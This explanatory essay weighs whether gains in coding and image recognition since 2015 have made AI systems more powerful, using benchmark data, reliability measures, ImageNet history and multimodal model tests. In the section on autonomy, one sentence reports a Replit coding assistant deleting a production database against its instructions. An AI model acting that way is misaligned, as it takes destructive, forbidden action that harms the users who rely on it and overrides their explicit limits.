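# Have a decade of gains in coding and image recognition made AI systems substantially more powerful?

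## What would it mean for AI systems to have become more powerful?

Image recognition means working out what a picture shows, such as the breed of a dog, the pedestrians in a street scene or a tumour on a scan. Code generation means turning a request in ordinary language into working software. For decades programmers tried to do both with hand-written rules and made slow progress. Since about 2015, software that learns from large numbers of examples has gone from being a limited aid to matching or beating people on many tests of both skills.

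It is harder to say whether these gains have made AI systems more powerful, because people use "powerful" to mean several different things. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. Most offices would find an assistant with middling skill at many tasks more useful.

### How the two kinds of system work

An image classifier is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, or weights. A photograph enters as a grid of numbers for the colour of each pixel. The network passes these through a series of layers, each computing weighted sums of the previous layer's results, and ends with a score for every label on a fixed list ("beagle", "fire engine", "teapot"). At first the scores are meaningless. To train the network, developers feed in photographs that people have already labelled, measure how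 far the scores are from the right answer, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many passes over perhaps a million photographs, they stop changing the weights. The label with the highest score is then the classifier's answer for any new picture. Because the list is fixed, a classifier with a thousand labels will assign one of them even to a picture of something that isn't on the list. It is a specialised model, meaning that it is good for one kind of task.

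A language model is trained the same way, on text instead of photographs. Developers split an enormous amount of text, including public program code, into short fragments called tokens and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. The text needs no labels because the next token in the document is the right answer. Developers then train the model further on examples of requests with good replies and, for code, on exercises where a computer can run the model's program and reward the model if the program passes its tests. When a person types a request, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats the process. A model that attempts many kinds of task this way is called general-purpose, and it is also multimodal if it takes images. Engineers can also surround the model with software, called a harness, that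 lets it read files, run code and act on the results in a loop, and the model and harness together are called a coding agent.

### Five meanings of "powerful"

The plainest meaning of "more powerful" is a higher score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Another is the ability to do a wider range of tasks. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 position paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, rates systems separately on performance (depth) and generality (breadth). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The paper grades performance against adults with the relevant skill: a "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one the 90th, an "Exceptional" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. It rates Deep Blue as Exceptional but narrow. It rates the chatbots of September 2023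 as general but only "Emerging", a little better than an unskilled person at most tasks, although it already rates them Competent at short essays and simple coding.

Those placings are three years old, but researchers still use the grid. A general system's grade is the minimum level it reaches on *most* tasks, so its coding could improve from Competent to Superhuman without changing its overall grade. There is also no agreed unit for breadth. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks should count and how many a system must pass. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposed degrees of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such schemes, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid, finds that existing tests miss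 much of human cognition and lack sound comparisons with people.

Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds when it repeats a task or meets a variation of it, and an average score doesn't show it. Two systems might each succeed on half of all attempts, but one solves the same half of the tasks every time, while the other has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Users of the first soon learn which tasks to give it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two with a formula. If a system solves a task in a share *p* of repeated runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², which equals 1 when it always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The first system therefore scores 1 and the second 0.

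One study ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times per task on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose considerably over the period. The study also scored overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness to rewording and faults, and how well a system's stated confidence matches its results. That score rose moderately on a simulated customer-service test and barely at all on a test of web research and file handling. The result shows that accuracy can improve without a comparable gain in reliability, but two benchmarks are thin support for a claim about a whole industry, particularly when one has only 26 usable tasks and the study used a single harness on each.

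AI systems could also become more powerful by working with less human help. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale from their grid. It runs from a tool that a person fully controls, through a consultant that does substantial work when asked (their example is a model that speeds up programming), to an agent that acts alone. Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but designers and users choose the level, and poor reliability should limit how much autonomy they allow. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, a system that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous worker. A programmer who reviews each suggestion loses a minute to a bad one, but nobody was there to stop an assistant from the software company Replit when it deleted a production database against its instructions.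 According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of this kind of system are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so a failure rate alone gives little idea of the damage.

The last meaning of power is effect on the world. Morris and colleagues deliberately exclude it, grading a system on the work it could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who also worked on the reliability study, consider it the most important meaning. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), which restates their essay of that year, describes a long causal chain from capability to social impact. A laboratory builds a model, a firm turns it into a product, individuals learn to use it, and organisations and laws adjust. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference trace the chain for coding, from language models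 to AI code editors to people making simple apps for themselves. Any of these steps can be slow. The slides give the example of a model that passes the bar exam, although lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

According to an outside summary of the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor break superintelligence into capability and power, and trace human power to tools rather than raw intelligence. In their own guide, they likewise attribute what is special about human intelligence to the mastery of tools, including AI. They also place many of the limits on an AI system's power outside the system, where a better technical design cannot remove them. On that view, a more capable model can make its users more powerful while gaining little power of its own.

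Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gives far more weight than Narayanan and Kapoor do to AI systems that improve their own successors. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the external bottlenecks would remain despite such improvement. The two sides disagree about whether enough capability would eventually overcome obstacles like regulation and institutional habit. The guide relies more on examples of slow adoption, such as air traffic control still running on mid-twentieth-century technology, than on measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction".

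### How to read a score

Raising accuracy from 50% to 59% adds nine points, as does raising it from 90% to 99%, but the first removes fewer than one in five errors, while the second cuts the error rate from 10% to 1%, removing nine in ten. Near the top of the scale, progress measured by accuracy can therefore appear to slow even though the error rate may still be falling by the same proportion. For this reason, some analysts plot the logarithm of the error rate, on which a steady proportional fall is a straight line.

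The difference between 90% and 99% reliability matters most when a job has many steps. If a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds or fails independently, a system that is 90% reliable at each step completes the job about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 99% per step, it completes the job about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

Steps in real jobs don't succeed or fail independently of one another, so the true success rate may be higher than the formula gives. A coding agent that runs its own program can catch and repair a mistake, and when errors are concentrated in a few hard jobs, more of the other jobs are free of them. The true rate may also be lower, because the steps of real work can be harder than the test items used to measure the 90%.

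Bad questions also limit what a test can measure. If the answer key is wrong on 3% of questions, a perfect system scores 97%, and a system that scores 99% has matched some of the mistakes. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, cites a review that found invalid-question rates from 2% on one mathematics benchmark to 42% on another. The chapter's chart is labelled "precision@50", which suggests that these are shares of the 50 questions that a detection method ranked as most suspect. If so, the rate across a whole test would be much lower. Even a low rate matters near the top of the scale, where systems miss only a few percent of the questions.

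### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to its maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Stanford HAI reports that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) estimates saturation for 60 text benchmarks. Its measure is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the uncertainty in that gap. The measure approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its uncertainty. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or above, which the paper classes as high or very high saturation.

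The count of "nearly half" depends on a judgement call. To stop the largest tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues compute the uncertainty as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions. On a test of 10,000 questions with a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 93%, their index is 0.70, just inside the "high" band. With the full question count it is almost zero, because 10,000 questions are enough to tell those two models apart. When they tried the full count, fewer than one benchmark in five stayed in the same band, but the ranking of benchmarks changed little, so the ranking is more robust than the count. The index also uses the best score so far as its ceiling, so five models that all score about 40% can register as saturation even though the task is far from solved.

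Even true saturation at the top of a scale can mean either that the systems have mastered the task or that the test is too small and too easy to reveal remaining differences. Akhtar and colleagues treat mastery as plain progress. In either case, the benchmark can't register further gains, so a flat line after that point is not evidence that the systems stopped improving.

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a system's training data. Like a leaked exam paper, it raises the score without improving the underlying ability. It can happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the web, where researchers post their benchmarks. A milder problem can arise without any leak, when developers use the same test for years and adapt their systems to its format and common topics. Stanford HAI notes research suggesting that standings on Arena, a leaderboard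 where people vote between models' answers, partly reflect such adaptation.

Keeping test questions secret stops models from training on them directly. Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests were no less saturated than public ones, but only four of the 60 tests they studied were private, too few to settle much. Questions written after a model's training ended are a cleaner check.

### Two hypotheses and five questions

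There are two possible explanations for the record in coding and vision. The hypothesis of *narrow gains* is that developers have achieved high performance on particular kinds of task, those with many examples and easy automatic marking, with little improvement on other tasks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises an early version, François Chollet's 2019 argument that benchmarks measure skill, which a system can acquire from enough training data without any general reasoning capacity. The hypothesis of *general gains* is that the same training has improved something that many tasks share, and that the progress in coding and vision reflects this broader improvement.

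Five questions can help to separate them.

| Question | If the gains are narrow | If the gains are general |
|---|---|---|
| Do gains hold on new test items? | Scores fall as items depart from familiar ones | Scores mostly hold |
| Can one system do many kinds of task? | Each kind needs its own model or its own dedicated training | One model copes with most kinds, including neglected ones |
| Do other abilities rise too? | Coding and vision pull away from the rest | Distant abilities climb as well |
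| Does performance survive long, loosely specified work? | Success collapses once nobody supplies a clear goal and a test | Success fades gradually and extends to longer jobs over time |
| Do outcomes in the world change? | Benefits stay in a few well-suited niches | Benefits spread across many kinds of work, perhaps slowly |

The answers will not carry equal weight. Success with new items shows that a gain is real but not that it is broad, since a classifier can do well on new photographs and still be specialised. A single model that handles a hundred kinds of task is better evidence of breadth, though its developers may have trained it on each kind separately. Transfer, meaning improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another, would be stronger evidence. A rise in many abilities at once does not prove transfer, because a laboratory with more money can improve its training on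 everything in the same year. For long work, researchers use the time horizon, which is the length of job a system finishes at a stated success rate, measured in the hours a skilled person would need.

AI systems can become more capable in general without improving equally at every task. Stanford HAI reports that a Google system won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while as of early 2026 the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks got 50.6% right, against about 90% for people. Someone who thinks the gains are narrow can cite the clock result. A few such failures are consistent with the hypothesis that gains are general, but each further one weakens it, and if it were consistent with any number of them, it would predict nothing.

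Outcomes are the hardest evidence to interpret. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the causal chain, productivity could stay flat for years after a system with very general abilities appears, because firms and laws take time to adapt. Flat productivity is therefore only weak evidence against general gains. A large effect also doesn't prove that a system has general abilities. Biologists around the world use AlphaFold, which only predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins and which Morris and colleagues classify as narrow.

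## How much better has software become at recognising images since 2015?

The longest record of progress in image recognition comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs. Its builders paid people on the internet to sort the photographs into over 20,000 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. From 2010 to 2017, a yearly contest used part of the collection, with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, including more than 120 dog breeds. Every team could train on the same photographs, and the organisers scored every entry on the same 100,000 test photographs.

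Each test picture has one official label, although many show several things. A photograph labelled "desk" may also contain a monitor and a mouse. To avoid penalising a system for naming one of the other objects, the contest allowed five guesses per picture and counted an error only when none matched the label. This measure is called top-5 error. Top-1 error is stricter and considers only the system's best guess.

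The winners' top-5 errors below come from the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), for years up to 2014, and from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), for later years.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Share of errors removed since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
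| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 37% (over two years) |

For the first two winners, programmers designed the visual features the software looked for, such as patterns of edges. AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, learned its own features from the pictures. It beat the 2012 runner-up, which used the older approach, by almost ten points, and a year later the vast majority of teams entered networks of the same kind.

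Most of the fall in this record had happened by the end of 2015, when the winning error was 87% lower than in 2010. Progress since then is easier to see in top-1 accuracy. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) measured 78.3% for a 152-layer version of ResNet, the 2015 winner, and 82.9% for the best model it tested. The highest figure in *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) was 91.0%. Top-1 error therefore fell from about 22% to 9% between 2015 and 2022. The 2022 models had also trained on far more pictures than the contest supplied, so the gain did not come from better network designs alone.

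### Where the human figure came from

The common claim that computers overtook humans at image recognition in 2015 is based on a human error rate of 5.1%, which comes from one person.

The contest's organisers built a web page that showed a test picture beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example photographs for each category. One annotator practised on 500 pictures, then labelled 1,500 more, choosing five categories for each, and got 5.1% of them wrong. GoogLeNet, a neural network, got 6.8% wrong on the same pictures. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 pictures and labelled 258, got 12.0% wrong, mostly by overlooking categories in the list. Labelling took about a minute per picture, though a rare dog or monkey could take several. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who competed against an early network on this task, writes that he had to learn a lot about dog breeds.

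Without that practice, people do much worse. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) describes five people who tried the same interface with no time limit. Their accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%. They were the researchers and a few friends, so the median shouldn't be taken as a figure for people in general. Still, the spread shows how much "human level" on this test depends on how long someone has studied the list.

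The annotator's 5.1% error rate is also imprecise. It amounts to about 77 wrong answers on 1,500 pictures, and a different draw of pictures could have moved it by about a percentage point either way. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first result below it, an error of 4.94%, but the difference is equivalent to only two or three pictures in 1,500. ResNet's 3.57%, later the same year, is more clearly below that one annotator's rate.

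"Delving Deep into Rectifiers", the paper that reported the 4.94% result, says the result does not show that machine vision is better than human vision in general. The kinds of mistakes made by GoogLeNet and the annotator support this, because the software knew more categories but the person was better at seeing what was in the picture. Of the annotator's errors, 37% came from confusing similar animals or other close categories, and another 24% came from not knowing that the right category existed. GoogLeNet rarely confused close categories, but 21% of its errors involved objects that were small or thin in the picture, such as an ant on a stem, and 13% involved photographs with colour filters. The annotator missed no object for being small or thin.

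### Why the record stopped moving

The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017. Researchers kept reporting top-1 accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, a second test set with public labels. By the time accuracy reached about 90%, the measure had become hard to interpret, because many of the answers still marked wrong were good ones.

Vasudevan and colleagues checked a model's mistakes by hand. They ran a Google model with three billion weights and a top-1 accuracy of 89.5% on a subset of about 20,000 pictures for which an earlier team had recorded all the labels it considered acceptable. Roughly one picture in five had more than one. When any of these labels counted as correct, the model scored 96.3% and made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five reviewed them all. In 221 cases, no earlier model had given the same answer, so nobody had judged it before. The panel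 decided that in 140 of those the model was right or the official label was wrong. The model had labelled one picture "taxi" when it showed a yellow car with no taxi sign. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis, and found the same car and licence plate design.

After reviewing everything a second time, the panel decided that 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes should not count, because the model's answer was correct or unclear, or the official label was faulty. That left 378 mistakes and an accuracy of 97.9%. If the subset is typical, only about two of the model's roughly ten percentage points of top-1 error were real mistakes. A model could then gain a point of top-1 accuracy by learning which of several valid labels ImageNet's annotators tended to choose, without getting better at recognising images.

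ImageNet also labels some pictures inconsistently. Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 validation pictures that also appear in the training set, each with a different label. A model that memorised those training examples would be marked wrong on the validation copies. However, when they removed the duplicates and retrained the model, its overall accuracy hardly changed.

The corrected score is probably a little too high. The panel looked only at pictures the model seemed to get wrong, so it could find correct answers that had been marked wrong, but not wrong answers that had been marked correct because they matched a faulty label. The panellists also wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that other people might judge some answers differently.

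The panel rated about 40% of the 378 remaining mistakes as "major", meaning that a person who knew the categories would find them obviously wrong. For instance, the model mistook pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. From the major mistakes, Vasudevan and colleagues assembled 68 pictures on which at least three of four strong models made a major mistake. The best model not used in the selection got 42 of them right. The researchers found no statistical evidence that stronger models correct major mistakes before debatable ones.

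They also repeated the comparison with people, this time giving credit for any valid label. On 1,000 pictures, the best human labeller scored 97.4%, the Google model 97.8% and a second strong model 98.6%. The models' lead came entirely from plants and animals, where that labeller scored 95.4% and the second model 98.4%. On non-living things, the labeller scored slightly higher than the second model, 99.0% against 98.8%, a gap of perhaps one picture.

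### Do the gains hold on new pictures?

A decade of competition on the same test pictures could have produced software that works well on those pictures and few others. Recht and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the ImageNet test set with new photographs. They downloaded these from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that ImageNet's builders had also used, and kept to uploads from the same period so that objects such as cars and telephones would look similar. They then gave paid workers the original instructions and asked them to pick the pictures that belonged to a given category from grids of 48. The researchers drew ten of the chosen pictures for each of the 1,000 categories and removed any with wrong labels.

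Every model did worse on the new set, by 11 to 14 points for most. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. In top-5 accuracy, the best model's loss cancelled about five years of progress. Yet the ranking of the models barely changed, and their scores lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Models' absolute scores did not carry over to the new pictures, but each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. If teams had only been fitting their models to the old test pictures, later models, which had undergone more of this fitting, would have gained little on the new ones.

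Recht and colleagues suspected that accuracy had fallen because their pictures were harder. They made two more test sets from the same pool of candidates, using pictures that a larger share of the workers had picked. Average accuracy had been twelve points lower on their first set than on the original test, but it was two points higher on the set of pictures that workers picked most often. All three sets had correct labels and could have passed as fair copies of ImageNet. This small change in selection moved average accuracy by 14 points, so "90% accurate" describes a model's performance on a particular collection of pictures, not a fixed property of the model. Recht and colleagues could not rule out a penalty from tuning that affected all models equally, because it would leave the slope unchanged.

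Test sets with pictures like ImageNet's tend to show objects such as teapots upright and in the middle, because that is how people usually photograph them for the internet. In 2019 Barbu and colleagues introduced ObjectNet, a test set of 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, to avoid this pattern. Paid workers used a mobile app to photograph household objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and camera angles. Models that did well on ImageNet lost about 40–45% in accuracy on ObjectNet.

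Part of that loss came from how the test was run. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, objected that Barbu and colleagues had fed whole cluttered scenes to software built to name a single object. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), cropping each picture to the object improves performance by 20–30%, which accounts for much of the drop but not all.

Unusual angles cause errors on their own. *Objaverse* (2022) describes a test using 3D computer models of objects, each drawn from 12 random directions on a plain background to rule out the effect of clutter. A standard 50-layer ResNet named the object correctly in 21.4% of the pictures, but for 43.9% of the objects it was right from at least one direction. That gap exaggerates the effect of angle, because twelve attempts would raise anyone's score. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects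 in unusual poses* (2024) cites earlier work in which networks did worst on objects turned 90° from their usual position. People also have trouble when an object points straight at them or its most distinctive part is hidden, such as the face of a watch.

### Learning from captions

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a system that learned from image captions instead of a fixed list of labels. On its *CLIP* page, OpenAI presented it as an answer to three problems: labelled datasets are expensive, a standard vision model does only one task, and models that excel on benchmarks often perform poorly elsewhere.

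CLIP consists of two neural networks. One turns a picture into a long list of numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained them on pictures from the web and the text that accompanied them. Each training step takes a batch of *N* pictures and their *N* captions and computes how similar every picture's numbers are to every caption's, for *N*² pairs in all. It then adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of the *N* pairs that match a picture with its own caption and lower it for the other *N*² − *N*. After many batches, a photograph of a beagle has numbers close to those of sentences about beagles.

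To use CLIP as a classifier, a user writes a short description of each category, such as "a photo of a beagle", and the software picks the one that best fits the picture. The user can change the categories by changing the descriptions, without retraining the software. Used this way, CLIP equalled the accuracy of the original 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet without training on any of the contest's labelled photographs.

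CLIP also lost less accuracy on new pictures. OpenAI compared a large version of it with a 101-layer ResNet that had the same ImageNet score, 76.2%. On the test set that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, ResNet scored 64.3% and CLIP 70.1%. The straight-line formula above predicts 64.4% for a model that starts at 76.2%, so ResNet scored about what earlier models would have, and CLIP scored almost six points more. The difference was far larger on a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's categories, where ResNet scored 37.7% and CLIP 88.9%.

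OpenAI's explanation is that CLIP was never optimised for the benchmark. A network trained on ImageNet can exploit patterns in its pictures that don't hold elsewhere, such as a typical background, but CLIP had no opportunity to learn them.

CLIP's accuracy on unfamiliar pictures does not come mainly from near-copies in its training data, although that data came from the web and may have contained some. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing from a CLIP-style training set every picture that resembled the test pictures more closely than ImageNet's own training pictures did, then training new models on the rest. These models lost little accuracy and still did far better on the unfamiliar sets than ImageNet-trained models with equal scores on ImageNet. The experiment doesn't identify the main reason for CLIP's advantage.

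*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP's advantage was mainly on "natural" changes, meaning real pictures from other sources or in other styles. On the benchmark's other kinds of change, CLIP generally did no better than standard models.

Newer models have done well on at least one demanding test of artificial distortion. Older tests of this kind use blur and digital noise, which are common in the web pictures that models are trained on. *LAION-C* (2025) instead uses distortions that web pictures seldom contain, and it compared models with people in a controlled laboratory, over 11,400 trials. The best models matched or beat the best human observers. This comparison is more reliable than the one with a single ImageNet annotator, and it goes against the older view that people can cope with distorted pictures and software can't.

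Even models that were as accurate as people did not reliably fail on the same pictures. The study measured this overlap on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, and models scored between 0 and 0.4. A person looking at a picture would therefore struggle to guess whether the software will fail on it. LAION-C tests recognition of distorted images, so it doesn't show how well the same models would recognise an object seen from an odd angle.

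Researchers still treat unfamiliar pictures as an unsolved problem. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) describes a method for catching a classifier's silent, high-confidence mistakes. Its tests include corrupted pictures, renditions and naturally difficult photographs, with ObjectNet held back as a further check.

### Face recognition

Police forces and border agencies use face recognition, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested commercial systems for years. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on its own collections of photographs. Under the 2021 rules, a developer could submit only one algorithm every four months, which limited how far developers could tune their software to the test by trial and error.

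In the most relevant version of the test, the software receives a photograph of a face and searches a gallery of known people. It can fail by missing someone who is in the gallery or by returning a match for someone who isn't. The operator sets a threshold for how strong a match must be, and a stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but more misses. Without a threshold, the software returns its closest candidates for a human investigator to examine.

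In 2018, NIST reported "massive gains in accuracy" in face recognition over the previous five years, far larger than those from 2010 to 2013. At least 28 developers had software that beat the best of late 2013. With good portraits and a gallery of 12 million people, the best systems failed to find the right person in under 0.2% of searches. A year later, NIST reported that the best systems failed to rank the right person first in close to 0.1% of searches.

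By July 2024 the software company NEC had a miss rate of 0.15%, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). This figure comes from a stricter test than the 2019 one, so it doesn't mean that accuracy fell. The threshold allowed a false match in only one of every 1,000 searches for people outside the gallery, whereas the 2019 figure required only that the right face be at the top of the list. Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition evaluations showcase accuracy gains, new developers* also describes match rates as still improving in that month's reports. In August 2026 the French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) said that its latest entry made over 40% fewer errors on border photographs than its 2025 entry. This is the company's own account of its NIST results, and it doesn't give the error rate.

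All these rates depend heavily on the photographs. NIST attributed most of the remaining misses in 2018 and 2019 to long-term ageing, facial injury and poor image quality, and in its later tables, misses rise with the number of years between two pictures of the same person. For at least 10% of images in the 2018 report and at least 5% in 2019, the software found the right person but the match was too weak to tell from a false one, so a human had to decide. Side views were also a barrier for a long time, and NIST called recognition across a 90-degree turn of the head a "long-sought milestone".

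Even a low error rate also produces many errors when a system runs many searches. At one false match per 1,000 searches, an airport that checks 100,000 travellers a day against a watchlist should expect about 100 false alarms daily if almost none of the travellers are on the list. Customers may also get a higher error rate than the best one published. NIST (2020) compared two versions of NEC's software and found that the one that prepared photographs for searching much faster missed twenty times as many people.

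## How many visual tasks can one system now do, and which does it fail?

The face-recognition software that NIST tests does one job. Until recently most computer vision systems did too, because each task calls for a different kind of output. A classifier gives one label for the whole picture, and a detector draws a box around each object. A segmentation model marks which pixels belong to an object, and a depth model estimates how far away each part of the scene is. A company that wanted to find the cars in a street scene, trace their outlines and estimate their distance needed three models, each with its own training data.

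A multimodal model can attempt all of these tasks, and the user chooses between them by typing a request. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested six of these models on 34 visual abilities. For 33 of the abilities, they had comparison scores from people or other models, and the best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, equalled or beat the highest comparison score on 15. But these models fail many visual puzzles that people solve in under a minute.

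### How a language model takes in a picture

A language model works on tokens, so the software first has to turn the picture into tokens. Companies rarely publish the details of their latest models, but the usual method cuts the picture into a grid of square patches. A picture 448 pixels square, cut into patches 14 pixels wide, gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. A neural network called an image encoder then turns each patch into a long list of numbers that describes the patch and its surroundings. Developers often train this encoder on captioned images, as OpenAI did with CLIP. Another step converts each list into the form the language model uses for words, and the picture enters the model as 1,024 visual tokens alongside the user's question.

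The model then writes its answer one token at a time, as it does for a question without a picture. At each step, a calculation called attention gives every earlier token a weight, and tokens with more weight have more influence on the next one. If the question is about the colour of a car, a well-trained model puts much of the weight on the patches that show the car.

Because the model answers in text, it detects a car by writing the coordinates of a box around it. To outline the car, it lists points around the edge, and ordinary software joins them and fills in the shape. Rasheed and colleagues converted the systems' answers this way to score them with each benchmark's usual measure. The models produced some depth maps by writing code. To generate and edit pictures, the language model wrote instructions for a separate image model, so those tasks used two models rather than one.

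### Thirty-four visual abilities

The other five systems in the study were Anthropic's Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. All six received the same instructions and pictures, drawn from 55 benchmarks. The table gives some of the results from September 2026. The measures differ between rows, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

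| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | Best of the other five | Comparison model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 97.5 | – | 98.0 |
| Mathematics with pictures | 92.5 | 82.3 | – | 78.7 |
| Detecting objects | 89.1 | 87.0 | 78.4 | – |
| Counting | 82.7 | 80.3 | – | 94.0 |
| Outlining objects | 81.3 | 70.9 | 77.0 | – |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 72.7 | 61.1 | 98.9 |
| Estimating body pose | 75.2 | 52.5 | 83.6 | – |
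| Locating things in satellite images | 26.4 | 20.2 | 75.5 | – |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 23.1 | 57.1 | 82.0 |

Astra reached the highest comparison score on 15 abilities, came within 15% of that score on ten others, and fell further short on eight. This is good evidence that it can do a wide range of tasks, but not that learning one task helps it with another.

This breadth also belongs mainly to one system. By the same count, the other five each reached the highest comparison score on only two to five abilities. Fable 5 is among the best models at reading documents but poor at object detection, where it scored 31.1 and Astra scored 89.1. Part of that difference may be due to age, because Fable 5 came out three months before the study's Astra results.

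Some of Astra's wins are less impressive than they look. The comparison model is sometimes an earlier general-purpose model, not a specialised one. For questions about medical images, it is OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra's higher score shows progress between two general-purpose models. The human scores come from each benchmark's creators, who recruited and tested participants in different ways. Small gaps also mean little, since the best system trails the specialised model at outlining objects in video by 7.9 points in the paper's text but by 6.5 in its table.

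Other choices in the study make the systems look worse. Rasheed and colleagues preferred difficult benchmarks on which current systems still had room to improve. Astra's 77.0 for visual recognition therefore means that people still do much better on these harder questions, not that Astra is worse at naming objects than the models that scored about 90% on ImageNet.

### Interpreting a picture and measuring it

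Rasheed and colleagues found that the systems were better at interpreting pictures than at measuring or reproducing them precisely. This was clearest with satellite images. On questions about what the images show, the best of the six systems scored 50.0, against 43.9 for the comparison model. But at marking the exact area a description referred to, the best system scored 26.4, against 75.5 for a specialised model.

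The same pattern appears in three-dimensional tasks. Astra's error in estimating depth was over 40% higher than the specialised model's, and its error in reconstructing a scene from several views was 2.3 times as high. In one example, its depth map got the room's broad layout right but smoothed over fine surfaces and edges.

Restoring damaged pictures was harder still. On the usual measure, which compares the restored picture with the original pixel by pixel, the best general-purpose system scored 17.7 decibels and the specialised model 30.7. The scale is logarithmic, so a gap of 13 decibels corresponds to about twenty times as much squared error. Given a dark photograph of a bowling alley, Astra and its image model produced a bright, plausible version with five pins instead of four and different words on a banner. Such changes would be dangerous in a medical scan, though they might be acceptable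 in a holiday photograph.

Astra beat the specialised models at detecting and outlining objects, which fits the division less well because both tasks require a system to locate things. The detection result is partly explained by the scoring, which allows a margin of error that depth maps and restored photographs don't get. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover, so a box of the right size can be off by a third of its width and still pass.

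Pathology doesn't fit the division either, because the difficulty is partly a lack of knowledge. In the examples Rasheed and colleagues examined, Astra could find and outline cell nuclei in a tissue sample but often couldn't tell which type they were. They treat specialised visual knowledge as a weakness separate from precise measurement. With that addition, the division describes most of the results, but they drew it up after seeing those results, so it still needs to be tested on new tasks.

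Giving Astra more time to reason closed some of the gaps. For example, it raised 3D object detection to the specialised model's level. But the highest reasoning settings cost up to 13 times as much as the lowest, sometimes for a small gain. The general-purpose system can also call a specialised model for the part of a task it does badly, such as locating small objects in satellite images, and then interpret the result.

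### Puzzles that people find easy

People look over a complicated picture bit by bit. To follow one rope through a tangle, they move their eyes along it and look back when they lose their place. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a benchmark that tests whether multimodal models can do something equivalent. It has 17 kinds of task with five pictures each. Some require counting things scattered across the picture, such as separate fields in an aerial photograph. Others involve following a path or comparing fine details in different places. A program first lays out the shapes, which fixes the correct answer, and an image generator then redraws the layout as a realistic photograph.

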